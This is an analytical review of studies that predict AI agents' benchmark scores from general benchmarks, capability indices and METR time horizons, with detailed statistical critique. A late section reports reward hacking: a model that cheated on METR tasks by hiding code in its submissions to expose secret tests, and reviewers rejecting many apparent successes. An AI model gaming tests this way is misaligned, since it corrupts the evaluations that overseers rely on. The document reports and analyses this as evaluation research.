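*APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) found weak and mostly negative correlations between general and agentic benchmarks. *AgentVQA* (Gupta, Konan and colleagues, 2026) found moderate correlations between general benchmarks and a test about situations that agents face. *PACE* predicted scores on four agentic benchmarks fairly well from 100 selected questions.

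| Study | Predictor | Predicted score | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Whole text benchmarks | Agentic benchmarks | Up to 12 | Weak, mostly negative |
| Gupta and colleagues | MMMU-Pro | AgentVQA | Some of 22 | 0.67 |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPQA Diamond | AgentVQA | Some of 22 | 0.59 |
| Gupta and colleagues | ChartQA-Pro (questions about charts) | AgentVQA | Some of 22 | 0.44 |
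| Gupta and colleagues | AgentVQA's spatial questions | SpatialWorld (interactive) | 12 | 0.895 |
| *PACE* | 100 selected questions | Four agentic benchmarks | 14 | 0.67 to 0.89 |

The first row is in Pearson's correlation and the others are in Spearman's.

### Whole benchmarks as predictors

Qin and colleagues wanted to know whether developers can judge a model's agentic potential before they finish training it. For each model, they compared the base version's published scores on general benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and EvalPlus (short programs) with the instruct version's scores on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench and τ²-Bench. The base version has finished pre-training, and the instruct version has also learned to follow requests. The researchers list 12 models, but some comparisons have fewer because developers hadn't published every score.

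Most of the models scored between 80 and 90 on MMLU and GSM8K, while their scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from about 20 to over 60. Six models with MMLU scores between 86 and 88 had SWE-bench Verified scores that spanned 30 points. GLM-4.5 scored below 80 on GSM8K but did about as well on SWE-bench Verified as DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which scored above 92 on GSM8K.

Qin and colleagues conclude that general benchmarks don't measure the planning and responses to feedback that agents need. Range restriction could also explain much of the weakness of the correlations, since the models' general scores were so similar. Range restriction wouldn't make the correlations negative, but chance could. With 12 models, a true correlation of 0.3 comes out negative about 18% of the time. The negative results also come from the same few models, so they don't independently confirm one another. They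 are poor evidence that getting better at mathematics makes a model a worse agent.

The same study also found a single-turn test that does predict agentic scores. The researchers turned recordings of agents and people at work into about 6,000 questions for base models. In one type, the model reads the first part of a bug-fixing session and chooses the next step of the plan. In another, it writes the next command. Base models' scores on these questions had a strong positive correlation with their instruct versions' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

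So a test doesn't need many turns to predict agentic scores if its questions resemble the agents' work. The later training that separates base from instruct versions is also a less likely explanation for the weak correlations, because the new questions predicted agentic scores across the same gap. But this comparison includes even fewer models, since some developers haven't released their base versions. Some of the questions also come from SWE-bench Lite, which is drawn from the same collection as SWE-bench Verified, and this overlap may have raised the correlation.

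Gupta and colleagues studied models that can process images. AgentVQA has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, 200 in each of five domains: web agents, robotics, first-person video, games and spatial planning. In one type of question, the model sees a phone screen and chooses what to tap next. Because the models choose answers but never act, the correlations of 0.67, 0.59 and 0.44 don't directly measure how well vision or reasoning scores predict an agent's success.

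These correlations are also imprecise. The researchers used only 150 questions from GPQA Diamond and 250 from each of the other two benchmarks. Even if they had included all 22 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.59 would run from about 0.22 to 0.81. That is too wide to show that MMMU-Pro predicts agentic scores better than GPQA Diamond does, or that either predicts them better than ChartQA-Pro.

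The comparison with SpatialWorld does involve action, because models in that benchmark must complete tasks in simulated environments. Scores on spatial planning, the AgentVQA domain closest to SpatialWorld, correlate with SpatialWorld scores at 0.895, with a 95% interval of about 0.66 to 0.97. Answering questions and acting are therefore strongly correlated when the two tests cover similar situations. AgentVQA's other domains had lower correlations.

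Gupta and colleagues argue that agentic competence is a collection of domain-specific abilities rather than a single general one, but in their own data the domains appear to have a lot in common. Across all 22 models, the average Pearson correlation between domains is 0.73, ranging from 0.57 between web agents and first-person video to 0.88 between spatial planning and robotics. Correcting for the noise in 200-question tests would raise the average to roughly 0.85. These correlations are weaker evidence about models of similar strength, because the models range widely, from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.7 Flash, and some are included at two reasoning settings.

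Web agent scores correlate least with scores in the other domains, with an average correlation of 0.64. Gupta and colleagues examined a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers and attributed 78% of those in this domain to failure to locate the right element on the screen. A benchmark of graduate-level science would not detect that weakness. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro classified the errors itself, and the researchers checked only 100 of its classifications across all domains.

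### How *PACE* selects its questions

The method in *PACE* starts from about 44,000 questions in 19 non-agentic benchmarks and the scores of 14 models on each question. To predict an agentic benchmark, it does the following:

1. It calculates the rank correlation between the models' scores on each question and their scores on the agentic benchmark. It keeps a group of questions with the largest correlations, whether positive or negative.
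2. It runs a singular value decomposition, a technique closely related to principal component analysis, on the whole table of questions. This measures how much each question contributes to the main dimensions along which models differ. The method multiplies that contribution by the size of the question's correlation with the agentic scores and selects a second group with the highest products.
3. It summarises each group of questions by a few dimensions and fits a linear regression from these to the agentic score. The final prediction is a weighted average of the two regressions' predictions.

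The method selects questions regardless of the sign of the correlation, so it can include questions that the better agents get wrong more often.

With 44,000 questions and only 14 models, many questions will match the agentic ranking by chance. If six of 13 models answer a question correctly and the question has nothing to do with agentic ability, its correlation with the agentic ranking will still be at least 0.7 in absolute value about 1.4% of the time. If just a tenth of the questions divided the models this evenly, about 60 would reach 0.7 by chance.

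The researchers guarded against this by leaving out one model at a time. In each of 14 rounds, they selected the questions and fitted the regression using the other 13 models, then predicted the missing model's score. They had to repeat the selection every round because, with all 14 models included, the choice of questions would already depend on the model being predicted. For example, lasso, a form of regression that selects questions as part of the fitting, ranked the models perfectly on SWE-bench Verified when fitted to all 14, but its predictions for missing models had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with the real scores.

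The researchers tuned the method's settings, such as the number of questions in each group and the weight of each regression, on held-out models. If they report prediction errors for those same models, the errors are somewhat too low. Also, 11 of the 14 models have a related model from the same developer in the data, so when the method predicted Kimi K2, for example, it could learn from Kimi K2.5. Leaving out a whole developer at a time would be a stricter test.

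### How accurate the predictions are

| Agentic benchmark | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions that require tools) | 5.8 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.1 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.2 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench (writing tests that expose bugs) | 5.1 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.8 | 0.81 | 84% |

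The abstract of *PACE* reports an average error under 4 points and an average rank correlation above 0.80. For each measure, two of the four benchmarks fall short of the threshold.

SWE-bench Verified has the smallest error, 2.1 points, but also the lowest correlation, 0.67. The error is probably small because the models' scores are close together, so even a poor prediction can't be far off. Lasso hardly ranked the models, yet its average error there was only 2.8 points, which makes the 2.1-point error less impressive than it looks. With 14 models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation is 0.22 to 0.89.

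Besides Lasso, the researchers compared their method with ridge regression and with running a random part of the agentic benchmark. They didn't compare it with the simplest alternative, predicting the agentic score from each model's average score on the 19 benchmarks, so we can't tell how much the selection adds to a plain measure of general capability. In Zhu's data, the average of the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variance in economic benchmarks, some of them agentic.

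Other results suggest that the exact choice of questions matters little for the ranking. Ridge regression, which chose its 100 questions differently, had an average rank correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.81 for the main method, and the two matched on GAIA. With only 25 questions, the main method reached 0.83. If many different sets of questions rank the models about equally well, they may all be measuring the same general dimension. The choice of questions mattered more for the size of the errors, which averaged 5.2 points with ridge regression and 3.8 with the main method.

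The accuracy also depends on resampling. Agentic benchmarks have few tasks, so the researchers resampled the tasks 300 times and fitted their regression to all the resulting scores. Without resampling, the rank correlation for SWE-bench Verified fell from 0.67 to 0.39. Resampling should hardly matter in an ordinary linear regression, because the resampled scores average out to the original ones. The large drop suggests that the predictions are sensitive to how strongly the regression limits its coefficients, and that 14 models are too few to determine how strong that limit should be.

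### Why whole benchmarks and selected questions give different results

Selected questions from a benchmark can predict agentic scores much better than the whole benchmark does. Suppose 30% of the variance in a benchmark's scores comes from a group of questions that correlates with agentic scores at 0.9, and the rest comes from questions unrelated to both. The whole benchmark then correlates with agentic scores at only 0.9 × √0.3, or 0.49, compared with 0.9 for the useful questions alone. So Qin and colleagues could find that whole benchmarks predict little even if some of the questions in them are good predictors.

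Correlations also depend on how much the models differ in ability. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tests reasoning about Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places according to fixed rules. For instance, models have to find the fewest moves that bring enough tokens to a target. Overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the Artificial Analysis index across 28 model configurations. In the full set of 36 configurations, scores on the hardest questions ranged from 21% to 78%. Such a wide range makes a strong correlation likely, unlike the narrow range of MMLU scores in the study by Qin and colleagues.

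PetriBench also shows correlations weakening on hard tasks that involve no tools or actions. The first principal component explained 91.7% of the variance across its tasks at the easy level, 87.3% at medium and 78.9% at hard. Koussios and colleagues attribute the decline to strengths and weaknesses that appear only on harder problems. A floor effect may contribute, since half the configurations scored 28% or less at the hard level, where guessing would give 25%. Either way, a low correlation between an easy reasoning test and a hard agentic one may be due to the difference in difficulty rather than to anything specific to agents.

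### What the selected questions have in common with agentic work

The results in *PACE* are good evidence that single-turn questions can roughly predict how current models rank on these four benchmarks, but much weaker evidence that the questions test the skills agents use. For SWT-Bench, in which models write software tests, the method selected 56 planning problems, 44 questions about images and no programming questions. For SWE-bench Verified, also a text-only programming task, 65 of the 100 selected questions involve images and only seven involve writing code.

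The researchers explain that most of the 14 models already do well on short coding questions, which therefore don't separate them, whereas image questions do. That is plausible, but it means the image questions are a proxy for something else, perhaps general capability or how recent a model is. If some of the models handle images poorly or not at all, the questions might mainly identify those models, which could be worse at programming for unrelated reasons.

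At most three of the 100 questions selected for any agentic benchmark involve error recovery. Either recovery contributes little to the differences between these models, or it happens to correlate with the abilities that the questions measure. In the second case, a developer could break that correlation by training a model to recover from its mistakes without improving its answers to image puzzles, which would raise its agentic score but not its predicted score. Several agentic benchmarks have large weights on Epoch AI's second component, which suggests that developers improve agentic performance separately to some extent.

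*PACE* warns that a developer who knows the selected questions could train on them and raise a model's predicted score without making it a better agent. The researchers also expect larger errors for models with a new architecture or type of training, and recommend refitting the method regularly.

Leaving out one model at a time doesn't test how well the method predicts the scores of later models, because the method can use newer models' scores to predict an older model's. To test that, researchers would have to select the questions and fit the regression using only models released before a certain date, then predict the scores of models released after it.

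## Forecasting agentic performance from a general capability measure

*PACE* needs a model's answers to 100 questions, so it can't predict the scores of a model that doesn't exist yet. A forecast for a future model has to start from something known in advance, such as the release date or the compute a developer plans to use. The usual method predicts a general capability measure from the date or compute, then converts that measure into an agentic score.

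### The two steps

With release date as the input, the equations are

general measure = c × date + d

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(-(e × general measure + f))).

The forecaster first fits a straight line to the general capability scores of the leading models at each date, then uses a logistic curve to predict agentic performance from the general score. ECI uses the same S-shaped curve for each benchmark. Forecasters who start from compute instead of date use its logarithm, so every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the general score. Using a general measure helps because many more models have general scores than agentic ones, which makes the trend over time easier to estimate.

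Here is an example with invented numbers. The best model's general capability measure is 100 in January 2025 and rises by 12 points a year. The expected score on an agentic benchmark is 1 / (1 + exp(-0.15 × (measure - 120))), so a model at 120 is expected to score 50%.

| January | General measure (invented) | Expected agentic score |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 100 | 5% |
| 2026 | 112 | 23% |
| 2027 | 124 | 65% |
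| 2028 | 136 | 92% |

The general measure grows steadily, but the score rises by about 40 points during 2026 and more slowly before and after.

An error in the first step therefore matters most in the steep part of the curve. If the general measure turns out 4 points (four months of progress) higher or lower than predicted, the expected score for January 2027 would be 77% or 50% instead of 65%, while the January 2028 score would be 95% or 86% instead of 92%.

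The second step adds its own error, because models with the same general measure differ in agentic ability. If the two errors are independent, their squares add, so typical errors of 13.5 points from the first step and 8 from the second give a total of about 16. But the errors may be related. For example, a new training method might raise the general measure faster than expected and also make models better agents than that measure implies. Errors of these sizes would then both make the forecast too low, by about 21 points in total.

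The upper part of the curve is hard to determine if every model tested so far has a low score, because many different curves start in nearly the same way. A logistic curve is almost exponential far below its midpoint. The next table compares the curve from the example with a slightly steeper one and with one that levels off at 50%, which could happen if half the tasks were impossible.

| General measure | Original curve | Steeper curve | Maximum of 50% |
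|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 100 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 105 | 9.5% | 10.9% | 8.7% |
| 124 | 65% | 79% | 39% |
| 136 | 92% | 97% | 48% |

A score of 10% on a benchmark of 100 tasks has a standard error of 3 points, so scores from a few models with a general capability of 105 or less could hardly distinguish the curves. Yet the curves' predictions differ by up to 40 points at a capability of 124. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges a related problem, which is that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them. A forecast based on such an estimate would predict that scores rise later than they actually do.

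### Predicting agents from ordinary benchmarks

The approach comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024). Ordinary scaling laws describe one model family at a time, because developers with different data and methods get different results from the same compute. But a family usually contains only three to five model sizes, too few for a reliable curve, so Ruan and colleagues wanted to combine families.

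They collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. They treated these three components as capabilities and proposed two equations:

capability = family's efficiency × log(compute) + family's constant

transformed score on a new task = sum of (weight × capability) + constant.

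Each family has its own version of the first equation, but all families share the second. In the families with known compute, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute (R² above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit). A fit this close is fairly easy to get with so few models in each family.

Ruan and colleagues then tested the second equation on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of agentic tasks. They left out the top 10% of models on each, fitted the equation to the weaker ones, and predicted the scores of the models they had left out. The predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and for GPT-4 on AgentBoard were accurate, although these models scored well above the others. HumanEval had a large weight in the predictions for both benchmarks, which suggests that programming ability mattered for these agents.

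However, these are only three predictions for two models. They also relied on GPT-4's and Claude 2's scores on ordinary benchmarks, which nobody has for a future model. The developers hadn't disclosed how much compute they used to train these models, so Ruan and colleagues couldn't test the first equation on them. The result is good evidence that general and agentic scores were related among the models of 2023, but it doesn't show how well anyone could have forecast GPT-4's agentic scores before its release.

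Ruan and colleagues also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The curves predicted performance well on tasks such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words, which some researchers had thought would improve in sudden, unpredictable jumps. This was a stricter test than holding out existing models, but the predictions again relied on the new models' scores on other benchmarks.

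### A forecast for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues tested the full forecast, from release date or compute to score. They compared six methods on their 38 models, sorted by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical error for leading models, in percentage points.

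| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method used a model's release date to predict its score on the first principal component, then used that score to predict benchmark performance. To forecast agent performance, the researchers replaced the component with the Chatbot Arena rating, because almost every leading model has one.

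Testing only the second step, using models' actual ratings, gave a typical error of 8.0 points, not much below the 9.5 for the full route. This suggests that most of the error comes from converting the rating into a score, although the 8.0 figure covers all models and the 9.5 figure covers only the leading ones.

The test has two weaknesses as a guide to forecasting agents. All six of its benchmarks consist of questions or instructions that a model answers in one turn, so the results don't show whether ratings predict agentic scores. Some of the test periods were also only two months long, while the researchers were forecasting almost a year ahead.

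For the agentic forecasts, the researchers ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Every model used the same simple agent, which had a command line, Python and a file editor and could send at most 50 messages. The RE-Bench scores, which measure AI research engineering, covered eight models and came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

A second forecast included the best published results from more elaborate agents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the plain agent and 62% with the best public one. No general measure of the model could predict that difference, since the model was the same in both cases.

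| Benchmark | Plain agents, January 2026 | Best agents, January 2026 | Date for a high score, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.0 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The forecast dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best agents are used. On RE-Bench, a score of 1.0 matches the human experts, and the forecast's interval is so wide that hardly any result could prove it wrong.

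On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast of 54% for plain agents was much too low. When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported 77.2% with a simple agent that had only a command line and a file editor. It reported 82.0% when the system made several attempts in parallel and chose among them. The forecast of 87% for the best agents was much closer.

The difference in score between simple and elaborate agents had also shrunk, from 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers had probably trained newer models to do much of what the elaborate agents used to do, such as planning and checking a repair. Training models to reason at length before answering could also change the relationship between the rating and the agentic score. If it did, even a perfect forecast of the rating would have given the wrong agentic score.

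The benchmark may also limit how high scores can go. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that many of the SWE-bench Verified problems it had audited were flawed. If a problem's tests reject correct repairs, the highest score a model can earn honestly is below 100%. Pimpale and colleagues fitted a curve that rises to 100%, so their predicted date for a 90% score might be too early even if they were right about how capable the models would become.

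### From ECI to the time horizon

Forecasts can instead target METR's time horizon, which has no maximum score and can keep growing as long as METR has harder tasks to test. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take to finish it, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* relates the time horizon to the capability measure behind ECI with a straight line:

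ln(time horizon in minutes) = 3.69 × capability - 4.58.

On the original capability scale, which Epoch AI later converted to ECI points, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. These scores give time horizons of about 4 minutes and 3 hours. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of about 5 ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

The researchers fitted the line to a random 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the other 40%, where R² was 0.85. They don't give the exact number of models, but it was probably about 26, because they describe 13 as around half. The test would then have covered only about ten models.

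Individual benchmarks mostly did worse. GPQA Diamond had an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. The other 20 shared fewer than five models with METR's data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but it shared only about ten models with METR's data, so the test would have included only about four.

SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means its predictions were worse than giving every model the average value. This is surprising, since METR's tasks are also mostly about software. The result could be due to the small sample, and it doesn't show that software tests are poor predictors in general.

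As in the *PACE* test, scores from newer models could help predict those of older ones. But a forecaster has to extrapolate beyond the known values, where any curvature in the relationship matters more.

### Extrapolating the line

The capability measure rose by 0.55 units a year among leading models, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. According to the equation, this growth multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, doubling it about every four months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* forecasts a time horizon of 17 weeks by October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

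That interval appears to be too narrow. Over three years, the uncertainty in the growth rate adds up to 0.66 units of capability, which the equation converts to an 11-fold difference in time horizon. The published interval also spans a factor of about 11, so it seems to include only the uncertainty in the growth rate, and not the scatter around the line or the possibility that the line bends.

The growth rate has also changed before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that growth in ECI accelerated by 90% starting in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% starting in October 2024. If a fixed straight line related ECI to the logarithm of the time horizon, both would have accelerated by the same percentage at the same time. The dates and sizes are uncertain, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* cites an estimate of about 75% for the time horizon, so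 the mismatch is only weak evidence against a fixed line.

The rise of reasoning models probably explains much of the acceleration. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score has grown by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. A line fitted to the earlier models would have missed much of this growth.

### How the predictions have done

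In December 2025, Epoch AI made predictions from ECI using a relationship with an R² of 0.92, according to the news site Aigazine. METR's estimates as of March 2026 were quite different from those predictions.

| Model | Predicted time horizon (hours) | METR's estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 | 4.9 |

Each prediction was within a factor of two, which is reasonable for a measure that had grown from minutes to hours in under three years. But the model predicted to do best did worst, so the close fit across generations didn't hold for models released within a few weeks of one another.

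The index itself is too imprecise to rank models that close together. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Gemini 3 Pro's ECI runs from 151.5 to 158.4. At 5 points per doubling, that range would correspond to a 2.6-fold difference in time horizon even if the line were exact.

Some of the errors also seem to depend on the developer. *tdko's Shortform*, a 2025 forum post, reported a time horizon of 39 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 90 for OpenAI's o3 and 80 for Claude Opus 4. The ECI of an earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was only about 2.4 points below o3's, which would imply about 64 minutes. Claude Opus 4 did better than expected, since its capability of 2.26 implies 43 minutes, about half its actual time horizon.

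SWE-bench Verified scores show the same pattern. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that its general measure predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which tests how well models can work out where a photograph was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Adding more benchmarks of general capability doesn't average out errors like these. A separate adjustment for each developer might help, but it would fail if a developer changed its priorities.

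For models released in 2026, the most direct check uses Anthropic's internal version of ECI, which adds many private benchmarks, so its values aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* (2026), by a statistical consultant who has worked with both METR and Epoch AI, found a nearly perfect relationship between this internal ECI and the logarithm of the 50% time horizon (R² above 0.99). It predicted a time horizon for Claude Mythos Preview of 40.3 hours at a 50% success rate and 5.5 hours at 80%.

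METR then tested an early version of the model. The 50% time horizon was above 16 hours, too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably. The 80% time horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, a little over half the prediction.

This apparent failure neither confirms the relationship nor clearly contradicts it. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* (2026), by the same consultant, points out that Anthropic's index value belonged to the version released in April. The UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. By then Anthropic had also recalculated the index from fewer benchmarks, which lowered the 80% prediction to 4.6 hours.

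The 50% predictions vary even more. After the recalculation, the consultant's estimate for Mythos Preview fell from 40.3 to 33.8 hours. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours for the same model by starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon and converting the increase in ECI into 2.86 doublings. The longest task in METR's collection at the time was 30 hours, so METR could not have tested any of these predictions. METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes.

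### Whether the predictions apply to ordinary work

Even an accurate prediction of METR's time horizon might not indicate the length of tasks the same model can finish at work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from ECI with figures OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, models could finish internal tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated time horizons were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

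Part of this gap comes from how people measure task length. METR times generally skilled people, and a specialist who already knows the project may be up to ten times faster. But even a factor of ten would leave the extrapolations three to four times too long. The remaining difference may come from the choice of tasks, because METR mostly needed tasks that a program could score as a success or failure.

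A forecaster could correct for a constant gap by expecting each time horizon to reach ordinary work two years later. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 25 ECI points, which takes less than two years at the recent rate of growth. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay will lengthen, and the forecast will need a different slope as well as a different starting point. Four months is a short period, though, and researchers may give AI systems harder tasks as the systems improve, which would hide some of the progress.

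*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None, not even the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee. A general index can rank models correctly and still give little idea of whether the best one is good enough for a particular job. To predict that, a forecaster must fit the second step to results from the job itself.

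## What evidence would show that agentic capability scales

Agentic scores might rise with calendar time, training compute, inference compute or general capability. All four usually increase together from one generation of models to the next, so a test of any one of them needs to vary it while holding the others as steady as possible.

| Input | Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
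| Calendar time | Give successive leading models the same tasks, harness and scoring rules | Scores stop rising well below the maximum |
| Training compute | Train several sizes of model with one recipe and run them in one harness | Larger models predict text better but do no better as agents |
| Inference compute | Give one model different budgets for the same tasks | Success levels off after a small increase in budget |
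| General capability | Compare models released at about the same time | Models with higher general scores do no better as agents |

### Successive models on the same tasks

METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence that agentic performance rises over time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on most of its tasks and runs each AI agent six times on every task. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the time people take, and reads the time horizon off that curve.

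METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 5.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026, then corrected it to 4.9 hours in March. Its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which is less than five months newer, was at least 16 hours, more than three times as long. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this is a single data point. Mythos Preview's longer time horizon might also be due to an unusually large increase in training compute that developers can't sustain.

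The UK's AI Security Institute published a second series, on cybersecurity tasks, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026). Progress on those tasks exceeded the earlier trend. The institute also estimated that METR's 80% time horizon was doubling every 4.2 months.

METR has had to change its tasks to keep up with the models. The January release increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR attributes the resulting changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The next month, METR (2026) called the larger set "nearly saturated" in a progress report.

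METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and used longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

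A tenfold increase in the time horizon can also require a larger or smaller improvement in capability, depending on where it starts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose almost as METR assumes. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

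METR's January estimates put the time horizon of GPT-4 at about 4 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at about an hour. The leading models therefore crossed the flat stretch mostly in 2023 and 2024, so the growth in time horizons in those years probably overstates how much the models improved. The flat stretch does not explain the rapid growth since then.

Records of real work show much slower progress. In September 2026, Naam read OpenAI's January to July figures on its internal tasks as flat, with 80% success on tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam also found slow growth from June to October in OpenAI's November update, which uses a different method and covers a longer period. Google's figure covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

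Both kinds of evidence may be right, because they cover different work. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In METR's studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when METR assessed the work as a whole instead of scoring it with a program. The claim about time therefore has strong support for tasks that are easy to check and much weaker support for agentic work in general.

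### How the harness and scoring rules change the result

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments behave, and GPT-6 Astra's score on it depends on the harness. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the information a model keeps available as it works. Comparing an older model in the first harness with Astra in the second would mistake this 37-point difference for progress between models.

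METR chooses a harness for each model after trying it on a small set of practice tasks. This gives every model a fair chance, but the resulting trend reflects improvements in both models and harnesses. Researchers can separate the two by running an old and a new model in both an old and a new harness. If the new harness helps only the new model, part of the improvement comes from using them together.

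Scoring rules can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one case, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. METR calculated three time horizons from the same runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
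| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | Over 270 | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. That gap equals a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

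METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and none of the scoring rules measures what the model could have done without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task properly, and counting it as success overestimates the model if it couldn't. Discarding attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several long tasks that would have helped locate the model's limit, which explains the very wide interval.

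Other models cheat too. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. To compare models fairly, researchers need to set the scoring rule before they see the results.

### Training compute with a fixed recipe

To test how training compute affects agentic capability, a developer would train several sizes of one model with the same kind of data and the same post-training. The developer would then run every model on each task several times, using the same harness.

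Suppose five such models use 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 units of compute, and the first four succeed at 10%, 18%, 30% and 46% of agentic tasks. Extending a straight line through the logits of these scores gives 63% for the fifth. A score near 63% would support the claim. It would count against the claim if the fifth model also scored 46%, despite predicting text better than the fourth.

The number of tasks limits the precision of such a test more than the number of runs does. In METR's tests, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its score on 100 such tasks has a standard error of 5 points with one run per task and 4.2 points with six. Even unlimited runs would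 leave an error of 4.1 points, because the score still depends on which tasks are in the test. Comparing models on the same tasks cancels some of this error.

No published series of this kind appears to include agentic tasks. Ruan and colleagues related compute to general capability within model families, but they had to combine families to predict agentic scores. Developers sell several sizes of the same model, such as GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, but these are a poor substitute because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much compute each one took or whether it trained them all the same way.

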